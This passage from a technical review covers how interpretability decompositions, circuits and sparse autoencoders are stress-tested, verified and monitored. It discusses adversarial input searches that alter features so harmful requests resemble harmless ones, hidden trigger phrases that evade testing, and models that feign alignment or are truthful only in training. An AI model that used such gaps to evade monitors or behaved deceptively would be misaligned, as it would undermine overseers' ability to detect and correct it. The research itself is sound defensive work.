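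This is why the adversary has to use the same settings for every input in a batch. Noise varies in sign from one input to the next, so a single setting can't exploit it everywhere, whereas a systematic mistake in the decomposition would show up on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by considering how people will use the decomposition. For example, someone who deletes the pieces for biology is very unlikely to amplify noise on an unrelated text by chance, and if they do, only a few inputs should be affected.

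That standard is sensible for editing a model but poor for rare critical inputs, because those few inputs may be the ones that matter. Sharing the settings across a batch also hides failures on rare inputs. If a piece is wrongly labelled unimportant on one text in a batch of 128, and removing it causes a divergence of 10 throughout that text, the batch average rises by only 0.08. The adversary can increase the average more by removing other pieces, so it is unlikely to remove that one. A tester could instead fill the batch with critical inputs, such as 128 versions of one dangerous request. The adversary would still have to find a flaw common to many texts, but ordinary text would no longer dilute the flaw's effect on the average.

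The results don't show how much of the divergence of 25.3 comes from amplified noise and how much from real mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a better decomposition could be substantially more robust, and are unsure whether the current one is robust enough for combining explanations.

### Mechanisms rarer than one token in a million

The count of 9,972 active pieces includes only those whose importance, averaged over text, exceeds $10^{-6}$. A piece that is fully necessary on one token in ten million has an average importance of $10^{-7}$, so it is counted among the 28,940 inactive pieces. Most of those probably do nothing, but the cut-off doesn't distinguish a piece that is never needed from one that is essential on a very rare input. The researchers also generated automatic descriptions for only the 10,000 most frequently active pieces, on the grounds that the rest provide too few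 examples.

Lowering the cut-off would help only if training had found the rare mechanism, and there are reasons both to expect that it did and to doubt it. This decomposition had thousands of spare pieces, unlike a sparse autoencoder with a full dictionary. With the weights in the table of losses, keeping one more rare piece at a position adds roughly 0.0003 to the loss. Keeping a piece therefore lowers the total loss if it reduces the divergence there by more than that, however rarely the piece is needed.

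The difficulty is that the second network has to learn from few examples when a rare mechanism is needed, and to raise the importance of the right piece. Training used 400,000 batches of 32,768 tokens, about 13 billion in total. A mechanism needed once in ten million tokens would have come up about 1,300 times, or in one batch out of 305. One needed once in a billion tokens would have come up about 13 times. Nobody has measured how many examples the second network needs.

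If training misses the mechanism, its weights are still in the sum, either in the remainder or mixed into other pieces, but with an importance of 0 on the inputs where the network needs them. The ablation search would expose this only on a batch containing such an input. A test batch of 128 texts has 65,536 tokens, so if the network needs the mechanism once in ten million tokens, the batch has about a 0.7% chance of containing such an input.

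A tester who has examples of the rare input can include them in training. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) trains on target inputs and general text at the same time. On the target inputs, an adversary attacks both the unimportant pieces and the remainder, so the important pieces must reproduce the network's behaviour on their own. On general text, the remainder stays on and handles everything unrelated to the target.

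The second stream, of general text, is essential. In a 12-layer model, the targets were the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". A decomposition trained on these two prompts alone reproduced the model's answers, but removing any of its pieces badly disrupted the model on other text. Training on the prompts alone had constrained the pieces only in the directions that the prompts' activations used, and left them arbitrary in all others. When training also included general text, the researchers could remove the pieces for either completion and leave the model almost unchanged elsewhere, with a KL divergence below 0.01.

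Targeting can still miss redundant mechanisms. As with a faithfulness score, one of two duplicate mechanisms is enough for a good match, and the pressure to keep few pieces favours dropping the other. An adversary can't detect the omission, because it can remove only unimportant pieces and so always leaves the surviving mechanism intact. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy model that they forced to learn the same copying task in each of two attention layers. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate pieces.

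They propose a check that removes an important piece from the full network and, separately, from a version that contains only the important pieces. If the first removal has almost no effect and the second does real damage, the full network has a backup that the decomposition left out. The check works only when the backup makes up for nearly all of the loss. It gave preliminary signs of missing backups in a decomposition aimed at CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, but not in the one for "np" and "pd".

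### Small changes to the text

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched over inputs. They looked for small changes to a text that greatly alter which autoencoder features are active. If $z(x)$ stands for the features active on text $x$, one version of the search looks for

$$\max_{x'}\; d\big(z(x),z(x')\big)\quad\text{with } x' \text{ at most one token away from } x,$$

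where $d$ is the share of the most active features that the two texts don't have in common. Another version makes the features of $x'$ as similar as possible to those of an unrelated text, again by changing one token. In one dataset the original texts were harmful requests and the unrelated ones were harmless, so a success would make a harmful request look more like a harmless one to somebody reading the features.

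The search adapts an existing method for getting chatbots to produce harmful text. The algorithm uses gradients to pick about 300 promising tokens for a position, tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats this 10 to 30 times. Li and colleagues attacked each position in turn, also tried adding a token at the end, and averaged the results. A real attacker would use only the best position, so the averages probably understate the danger.

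The experiments covered three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and used 200 pairs of texts for each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset. Changing one token typically left only 20% to 30% of the original top features in place and could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off.

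Some of this instability occurs without an adversary. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the top features stayed the same. But synonyms never switched any of the selected individual features on or off, so ordinary fluctuation can't explain the success of the attacks on single features.

Li and colleagues also argue that the attacks barely affect the language model itself. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the model's activations to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several cases no more often. This is evidence that the model still represented that concept, but not that the activations as a whole hardly changed. Because the autoencoder's only input is the activations, they must have changed enough to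 alter its features, and the researchers don't report by how much.

Some of the changes in the features may be correct. The search relies on the assumption that changing one token changes the meaning of a text only slightly, but adding "not" can reverse it. If the new token introduces a new subject, an accurate set of features should reflect that. The most worrying cases are therefore those where the probe still detects harmful intent but the features that normally accompany it are missing.

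### Searching for disagreement directly

Even when the features change a lot, the decomposition may still predict the network's output correctly. To find inputs where it doesn't, the search has to maximise the divergence between the decomposition's output and the network's. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also looked for inputs where this divergence is large, but they ranked random samples instead of optimising. They suggest using the worst-case score in the algorithms that find circuits, to make the resulting circuits more robust.

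The search that Li and colleagues used could be adapted to find inputs on which a decomposition fails. For each candidate token, the tester would run the network and the decomposition, then keep the candidate that made their outputs differ most. With a replacement model, the tester has to leave out the error terms, because they force the outputs to match. The amount of computation is manageable for small models. At the settings Li and colleagues used, the search tests between 1,000 and 6,000 candidates per position.

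A tester should then check what the highest-scoring text has changed. If the network's output has become erratic, the search may have found a weakness of the network that would be hard for any decomposition to reproduce. The decomposition has failed more clearly if the network still gives a confident, sensible answer and the decomposition gives a different one. Resetting the changed tokens one at a time will show which of them the disagreement depends on.

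### Choosing a fair adversary

The result of any search depends on what the adversary may do:

| The adversary may use | What a success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the original templates | The decomposition fails on its own task | Everything outside the templates |
| Any natural text | Ordinary users could run into the failure | Deliberate attacks with strange wording |
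| Any sequence of tokens | An attacker could cause the failure | Failures that the search doesn't reach |
| Any activations inside the network | The failure might occur, if some text produces those activations | Failures that begin in earlier layers |

Whether to limit the search to natural text depends on where the model's inputs will come from. A failure on a string of random symbols hardly matters if the model only summarises a company's own reports, but it does matter if anyone on the internet can write to the model, because an attacker may send that string. To keep the search within natural text, the tester can reject candidates to which a separate language model assigns low probability, although this also rejects some unusual wording that people really use.

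Searching over activations is easier than searching over text because activations are continuous, so the optimiser can follow gradients. But the search may arrive at activations that no text can produce. For example, a layer that takes its input from ReLU units never receives a negative value, so a failure at −3 is irrelevant. The tester can then search for a text that produces the activations at which the decomposition failed. Finding one proves that the failure can occur on text, but a search that finds none does not rule it out.

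A failure found by search is most damaging to a decomposition when the search was tightly restricted. A circuit that fails on a plain sentence from its own templates has failed at its one task, while a failure at arbitrary activations may mean nothing. If the search finds no failures, the result is much stronger evidence for the decomposition when the search allowed arbitrary activations than when it covered only a few templates. The tester should fix the permitted inputs before starting, because it is tempting to dismiss a failure as outside the intended range once it has appeared.

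The same applies to ablations. The princess sentence was a single text, so sharing settings across a batch couldn't stop the adversary from exploiting noise. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the adversary control only the pieces that were active somewhere in the original account of that sentence, and removed random amounts of the rest. This is a reasonable way to deal with noise, but it also keeps the adversary from controlling any piece that the original account wrongly left out.

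### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that the decomposition holds, because the search may have missed one. If Bushnaq and colleagues had stopped after 20 steps, they would have reported a divergence of 0.83 and missed the later value of 40.2. They had reason to continue because the divergence was still rising. But a search can also get stuck early, and the divergence then levels off below the highest value it could reach.

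In the network with the dormant unit, for example, the gap from the circuit "$y=a$" is 0 on every ordinary input, and a small change in any of the three values usually leaves it at 0. At $a=b=1$, raising $t$ would immediately increase the gap, but most software treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, so the computed gradient is 0 there too. A gradient search therefore has no direction to follow from any starting point and returns a worst case of 0. A simpler search that switches each value in turn finds the failure immediately from $a=b=1$, but not from $a=b=0$.

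Failures are harder to find in language models because there are far more possible inputs. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion possible pairs. If a failure requires one particular pair and neither token has any effect alone, a search through 6,000 candidates will almost certainly miss it. Only a proof that covers every permitted input could rule out such a failure.

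Even a search that consistently finds nothing can be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues could not activate the features that had been least active on the original text. They think most of these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them, which is plausible, but a live feature that responds only to a very rare phrase would have given the same result.

A failed search is more informative when accompanied by a positive control, in which the search is run on a network with planted triggers, using the same number of steps and starting points. If the search finds planted one-token triggers but misses two-token ones, its failure to find any in the unmodified network is little evidence against two-token triggers there. It also helps to plot the worst divergence found against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising when the search ends, the result is only a lower bound on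 the worst-case divergence.

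## Proving that a decomposition holds over a whole set of inputs

A proof covers every input in a set, even if the set is infinite, while a search can miss some. Researchers have proved quite different things about decompositions. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout small regions around known inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its average accuracy. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the main parts of a circuit would remain after a few changes to the set of examples used to find it.

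| Work | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Every input, or every ablation value, in the chosen regions | All inputs outside the regions |
| Gross and colleagues | The network's average accuracy over all inputs to a task | Whether the remaining errors fall on critical inputs |
| Anani and colleagues | Every discovery set that differs in at most $r$ examples | Whether the circuit matches the network on any input |

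### Covering infinitely many inputs

A verifier is a program that proves limits on a network's output without running it on every input. If each input to the earlier network, $y=a+10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+t-2)$, can take any value from 0 to 1, the sum inside the ReLU lies between −2 and 1. The ReLU's output then lies between 0 and 1, so the network differs from the circuit "$y=a$" by between 0 and 10. This calculation covers every input at once and identifies the dormant unit, which a gradient search on the same network missed.

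Limits calculated this way are often too wide. If part of a network computes $x-x$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The verifier can narrow the range by splitting the input region into smaller ones and checking each. For ReLU networks, it can in principle reach an exact answer, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time may grow exponentially with the network's size.

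Verifiers normally check one network, but a claim about a circuit involves two: the circuit and the full network. Hadad and colleagues handle this with a paired encoding. They attach a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both read the same input, fix the copy's missing parts at constant values, and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. A circuit $f_C$ is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network $f$'s output for every input in the region $Z$.

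They define a separate guarantee for ablation. Here the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ stay fixed, and the ablated parts may take any values $\alpha$ from $H(Z)$, the set of values that they would take on some input in the region. The circuit is patching-robust when, for each $x_j$,

$$\text{for every } \alpha\in H(Z):\qquad \lVert f_C(x_j;\alpha)-f(x_j)\rVert\le\delta .$$

To check this, they give the two halves of the pair different inputs and copy the ablated values from the network into the circuit. The result is much stronger than a test with zero or mean ablation, but it applies only to the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$, so a circuit could pass and still fail on a slightly different image.

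A greedy algorithm uses these checks to find circuits:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Take one part, beginning with the last layers, and ask the verifier whether the guarantee would still hold without it.
3. Remove the part if the verifier proves that it would. Otherwise keep it.
4. Continue until every part has had its turn.

Hadad and colleagues ran this on four small vision networks. Each circuit had to hold throughout the regions around three images that the network handled correctly. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with an ordinary check on the three images alone, then used the verifier to see how often the resulting circuits held throughout those regions.

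| Images | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that held | Verified circuit: average size | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

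The ordinary search took less than a third of a second. Ablation gave similar results. On the digits, 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation held over the full range of ablation values.

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, so a few well-chosen extra parts are enough to make a circuit match the network on the three images and everywhere around them. However, the comparison understates how robust ordinary circuits could be. The greedy search removes parts until the gap is close to the limit, so a tiny change in the image can push it over. Requiring a smaller gap on the three images would leave some margin and might produce a more robust circuit with almost no downside.

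The tolerance is also quite loose. For the digits and photographs, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2, and the proof did not limit the other scores, so the circuit could predict a different class from the network and still satisfy the guarantee. When Hadad and colleagues required every score on the digits to stay within 4 of the network's, the verified circuits needed an average of 28.1 of the 31 neurons.

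Verified circuits aren't unique either. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six parts in which one part alone reproduces the output on every possible input, and so do two other parts together. The greedy search can also keep two parts that cancel each other out, because removing either one alone breaks the match. Under certain conditions, requiring both kinds of robustness together prevents this, because a circuit that meets both requirements still meets them when parts are added.

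Running time is the main obstacle to using verified circuits on language models. On the photographs, the verifier took an average of 41 seconds for each part it considered. The version of GPT-2 small that Anani and colleagues searched has 32,491 connections, so a single circuit would take about 15 days at that speed. Each check would take far longer in practice, because GPT-2 small is much larger than the image networks. The digit network, for example, has 10,479 parameters.

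*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can handle pretrained transformers because it proves less, giving guarantees only about the attention of individual heads. For example, it can guarantee that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Such a proof could show that an induction head's attention pattern is not specific to one prompt, but it doesn't compare a circuit's output with the network's.

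### Turning an explanation into a proved accuracy

Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K. Each one has a single attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 parameters. They trained 151 from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation is simple. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number $b$. They also proved, for any weights whatever, that

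$$\text{average accuracy over all inputs}\;\ge\; b .$$

This general argument is short and needs to be made only once, so the length of the proof for a particular network is roughly the number of operations the program performs on the network's weights. The researchers compared 102 such programs.

The longest program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter program uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the network is right whenever the remaining positions all hold the same number, whether that is the largest number, the last number or one other number from the sequence, it is also right when they hold a mixture. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter programs treat all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and assume the most harmful one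 each time.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as interchangeable | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining varying terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The method missing from the last row deals with quantities that vary together. Suppose a score is the sum of $-y$ and $y+z$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimizing each term separately gives −10 and −0.1, for a total of −10.1. But $y$ cancels in the sum, so the true minimum is −0.1. Moving $y$ from the second term to the first before minimizing gives the right answer. Someone has to understand how the quantities are related to know that this will help, which is why better explanations allow shorter proofs.

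Gross and colleagues describe a proof of this kind as a "pessimal ablation", because it assigns the values that would harm accuracy most to everything the explanation leaves out. Unlike zero, mean and resample ablation, it can account for dormant components. An incomplete explanation weakens the bound without making it false. For example, a proof based only on "$y=a$" would have to allow for any contribution from 0 to 10 by the rest of the network, so it could establish very little about the output.

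The bound also measures how good an explanation is. One group of proofs assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number. These proofs were all the same length, but they could establish higher accuracy for networks that fit the assumption more closely.

Small unexplained errors are the main difficulty. The error from simplifying the head's attention is small when the researchers calculate it for the whole attention computation at once. When they instead simplify each matrix and assume that the errors combine in the worst way, the upper bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the proof worthless.

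Depth makes this worse. Suppose each of 20 layers adds an unexplained error of 0.01 and could at most double the error it receives, though it usually passes it on unchanged. If the errors have random signs, the total will be about 0.04. A proof that knows nothing about the signs or the doubling has to allow for

$$0.01\times(1+2+4+\dots+2^{19})\approx 10{,}486 .$$

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network stays small. They suggest considering the typical case instead of the worst case, which would give up the guarantee.

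Even a good bound on average accuracy may not cover the inputs that matter. A proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproved. But the method allows any distribution of inputs and any score, so a tester could prove a bound for dangerous requests alone if someone can define them mathematically. The tester can also concentrate on the unproved sequences, because the program counts a sequence towards the bound only when the network is guaranteed to get it right.

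*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended compact proofs to MLPs, using networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. Their MLPs approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, and the weights determine each rectangle's width and height. Running the MLP on every input takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. Using the rectangles could reduce this to roughly the sum of the two numbers.

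According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the method can evaluate an explanation from any source, but someone has to convert the explanation into a proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. It outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but only in principle. The proof's bound becomes looser whenever several features affect the same neuron. This interference between features can also break a decomposition on unusual inputs.

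### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Anani and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that replacing a few examples in the discovery set can produce a different circuit. Their method can be added to any algorithm that finds circuits:

1. Delete each example in the discovery set with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Run the algorithm on the examples that remain, and note which parts it includes.
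3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a part if it clearly appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent equally often, and otherwise make no decision.

Parts without a decision stay out of the final circuit. The vote of a certified part will survive up to $r$ insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor .$$

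The formula follows from the random deletions. If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and its result is then the same as without the changes. The changes can therefore lower a part's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. A part that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half, which rearranges to the formula.

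With a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the formula gives $\ln 0.6/\ln 0.9=4.85$, which rounds down to 4. Four changes can lower a part's share from 90% to 56%, which is still a majority, but five could lower it to 49%.

But a 56% share is below the 90% threshold, so the method might drop this part if it were run again on the changed examples. It might also add parts that were previously undecided. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged", but their proof shows only that certified parts keep their majority.

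The method is fast enough for ordinary vision networks and GPT-2 small. In the vision experiments, the 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one, because the researchers calculated each image's contribution once and reused it. With 50 images for each class, the guarantee covered one change. With 100 prompts for each language task, it covered as many as 59 changes, but this required a deletion probability of 0.99. At that rate, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none.

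The researchers then tested circuits derived from familiar photographs on unusual ones. Each circuit represents one class, such as crocodiles. Its accuracy is the share of images of that class that it identifies correctly when the rest of the network is set to zero.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
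| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs selected because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, and the certified circuits do recognise their classes much more reliably than ordinary circuits. But they are a poor account of what the network does. On the photographs selected to fool classifiers, the circuit is right and the network wrong at least 87% of the time. Anyone using the circuit to predict the network's behaviour on these images would expect the network to be almost always right, but it is nearly always wrong.

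The way the researchers measured accuracy partly explains the high scores. They tested each crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. For each set of images, they also reported each type of circuit's accuracy at the size that scored best. Somebody preparing for unknown inputs couldn't choose the size this way.

Certification may remove the parts of a circuit that a safety test needs. In the digital watch circuit, many of the removed neurons responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard these as misleading cues, which is reasonable if the aim is to find what represents a watch. But if the network relies on wrists to recognise watches, this could be why it fails on a watch lying on a table, and a circuit without those neurons won't predict the failure.

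Stability can make rare mechanisms harder to find. Suppose a component responds only to a dangerous phrase, and the method has certified it as outside the circuit with a radius of 4. If a tester learns of the phrase and adds four examples of it to the discovery set, the majority vote is guaranteed to still exclude the component. The method ignores a few odd examples by design, which protects the circuit from accidents in the data but also discards examples that might have exposed a gap.

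### How large a network anyone can fully explain

Compact proofs work best when the explanation leaves almost nothing out, and researchers have achieved that only for very small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, published a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as a challenge to the field. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network in the collection that the group's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

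ARC counts an explanation as complete when it leads to a good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which is worked out from the network's weights instead of from a sample of its answers. Unlike a compact proof, the estimate comes with no guarantee. ARC judges the estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. It also judges the explanation by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation has to take as given. Full understanding means this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network.

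The smallest network in ARC's three worked examples has 10 parameters and reports which of two numbers is smaller. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC showed that the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and that the network computes a weighted difference of the two numbers in each. In four regions the weights always produce the right answer. In the other two, the two weights are equal to within one part in $2^{11}$, so the network errs only in a thin wedge, and the predicted error rate is one in $2\pi\times 2^{11}$, or about 12,900. The explanation takes about 40 bits as given, 22 of them for the two near-equalities, and ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the selection applied in training.

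A 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would not count as understanding the network, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

The 432-parameter network does the same for ten numbers, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number up to a certain point, and another does the same but leaves out one of the recent numbers. They used these findings to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to this design. They had also ignored the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. As with compact proofs,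 knowing roughly what several parts do wasn't enough to explain how the whole network behaves.

ARC has since made progress on much larger networks, but only ones with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which have about 328,000 weights. The method tracks, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. For the same amount of computation, its error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than with sampling. The advantage grew for rarer events, which matter most for safety.

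Random networks are easier because training hasn't organised anything in them for a purpose. Training could create a unit like the one that responds to $t$, and a few summary statistics might miss it. ARC acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models", and hopes to build up to them from random ones. The method also needs a precise mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues give board games and simulated physics as examples where one exists. None exists for everything that people might type into a chatbot.

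The benefit for rare inputs could be large. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates for the most advanced models could reveal during training that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that someone who knows why a model is accurate in training could predict when it will stop being accurate, for example if it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at under 50%.

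### Whether a region can contain the inputs that matter

Verifying a circuit does not require a complete explanation, but it helps with rare critical inputs only if the verified region includes them. In the network with the dormant unit, if each value can change by up to 0.01 from the known input $a=b=1$, $t=0$, the bracket can reach 0.03 and the gap between the network and "$y=a$" can reach 0.3. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.1 would reject the circuit and expose the unit, although the unit is inactive at the known input. With the same 0.01 changes around $a=0$, $b=1$, $t=0$, the bracket stays below −0.9 and the circuit passes with no error. That region would need a radius of 1, which is 100 times as large, to include $t=1$.

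A small region can therefore reveal a mechanism that is close to switching on, but not one that needs a large change. For images, Hadad and colleagues used regions so small that people can hardly see the difference between the original photograph and another one in the same region. A paper label on an apple, like the one that fooled CLIP, changes a limited number of pixels by a large amount, so the labelled photograph is far outside such a region.

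Enlarging the regions lets the proof cover more images, but the circuit soon includes nearly the whole network and explains very little. When Hadad and colleagues raised the radius for the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the verified circuits grew from an average of 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

Changing the shape of the region may work better. The definition of input robustness allows any set of inputs, including one in which a small patch can take any values while the rest of the image stays fixed. In a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a patch of 8 by 8 has 192 values. Letting them all vary freely would cover every possible label in that position, including labels nobody has thought of. The verifier's limits would probably be much wider than for tiny changes. Hadad and colleagues tested only regions in which every pixel can change slightly.

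A tester can't change one word gradually into another. A region around a word's vector contains many vectors that belong to no word, and it may not contain the word that triggers a failure. The tester can instead define a finite set of texts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short symbolic program on every text in such a set. The solver either proves that they agree or returns a text on which they differ. Some circuits are too complicated to encode, so the solver checks a symbolic description instead, and the proof depends on how well the description matches the circuit.

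Whether a proof is worth doing depends on the size of the set. A template with two different names from a list of 100, one of ten places and one of eight objects has 792,000 versions, so a tester can run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many to run. Proofs are most useful between these extremes, when the tester knows roughly what kind of change might be dangerous but not which words would produce it. For the coding assistant with a hidden trigger phrase, the set could contain every phrase of up to three tokens at a fixed place in an ordinary request. A proof over these roughly 125 trillion texts would rule out any trigger of that length in that position, but not elsewhere in the request.

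## Checking a decomposition on each input during use

A proof covers only a set of inputs defined in advance. If nobody can define the critical inputs, developers can still check, as each input arrives during use, whether the decomposition seems to apply to it.

### From signal to fallback

Setting up such a monitor takes three decisions:

1. Choose a signal, a number that should be higher on inputs where the decomposition is less accurate.
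2. Set a threshold. Compute the signal on trusted inputs, for which earlier tests have shown that the decomposition works, and pick a value that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1%. These inputs should be separate from the discovery set, where the signal is likely to be unusually low.
3. Decide what happens to an input above the threshold. The system can run a full analysis of it, send it to a person, or carry on without relying on the explanation.

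Releasing the network's answer without the explanation is risky if the explanation was the only reason to think the answer was safe. The system therefore also needs a default, such as withholding the answer.

The most direct signal is the gap between the network's output and the decomposition's. In the network with a dormant unit, a monitor that compared the circuit "$y=a$" with the full network would flag the input $a=b=t=1$ the first time it arrived, even though nobody had thought to test it. This requires roughly one extra run per input. The gap is useless as a signal if error terms force the outputs to match, and it can't reveal a wrong explanation that happens to give the right output. The gap may also be large on too many inputs. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built disagreed with the original model's top prediction on half of their harder prompts. Most published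 monitors therefore use signals from inside the network.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

A sparse autoencoder provides one such signal, because its reconstruction error tends to grow on concepts that were rare in its training data. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used this error to decide when to trust an autoencoder's features. They classified images with CLIP and tried to improve its accuracy by strengthening the features already active on each image, which is a form of steering. Their signal was

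$$\mathrm{FVU}(h)=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\mu$ the average activation. A value above 1 means that the autoencoder does worse than always answering with the average.

They trained one autoencoder on three collections of images and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the error on training images from two of them. Above the threshold, the system used plain CLIP. The table gives accuracy on five of the six collections that the autoencoder had not seen:

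| Images | Plain CLIP | Steering every image | Steering with the alarm | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Scenes | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0% |
| Everyday objects | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.4% | 2.3% |
| Satellite photographs | 31.6% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54.2% |

The alarm prevented a loss of about six percentage points on aircraft and scenes. On food and everyday objects it was a false alarm, since steering would have helped slightly. The threshold was meant to flag 10% of familiar images, but it flagged nearly all of the food and everyday-object images. A false-alarm rate measured on trusted data can therefore be far too low once the inputs change.

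On satellite photographs, accuracy was lower with the alarm than with steering every image or steering none. When the threshold was loosened to the 99.5th percentile, 92% of the images were steered and accuracy rose to 31.7%. Steering was evidently not safest on the images with the lowest reconstruction error. A low error means that the missing part of an activation is small, but that part can still matter a lot to the answer.

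The fallback did little harm here because plain CLIP is an acceptable classifier. A safety team may not have an equivalent fallback, since the unmodified network could itself be dangerous.

### Unusual combinations of features

An autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct a strange input well by activating many features that it rarely uses. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore add a second term to the error:

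$$F=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature that was active 0.1% of the time has a weight of 6.9, and one that was active half the time has a weight of 0.

They tested the score on a small language model trained only on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When 80% of the words contained a typo, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean flagged 98.2% of the misspelled texts and 0.9% of the clean ones. Texts with fewer typos were harder to detect. The chance that a random misspelled text scored above a random clean one fell from 0.999 with typos in 80% of words to 0.815 with typos in 20%.

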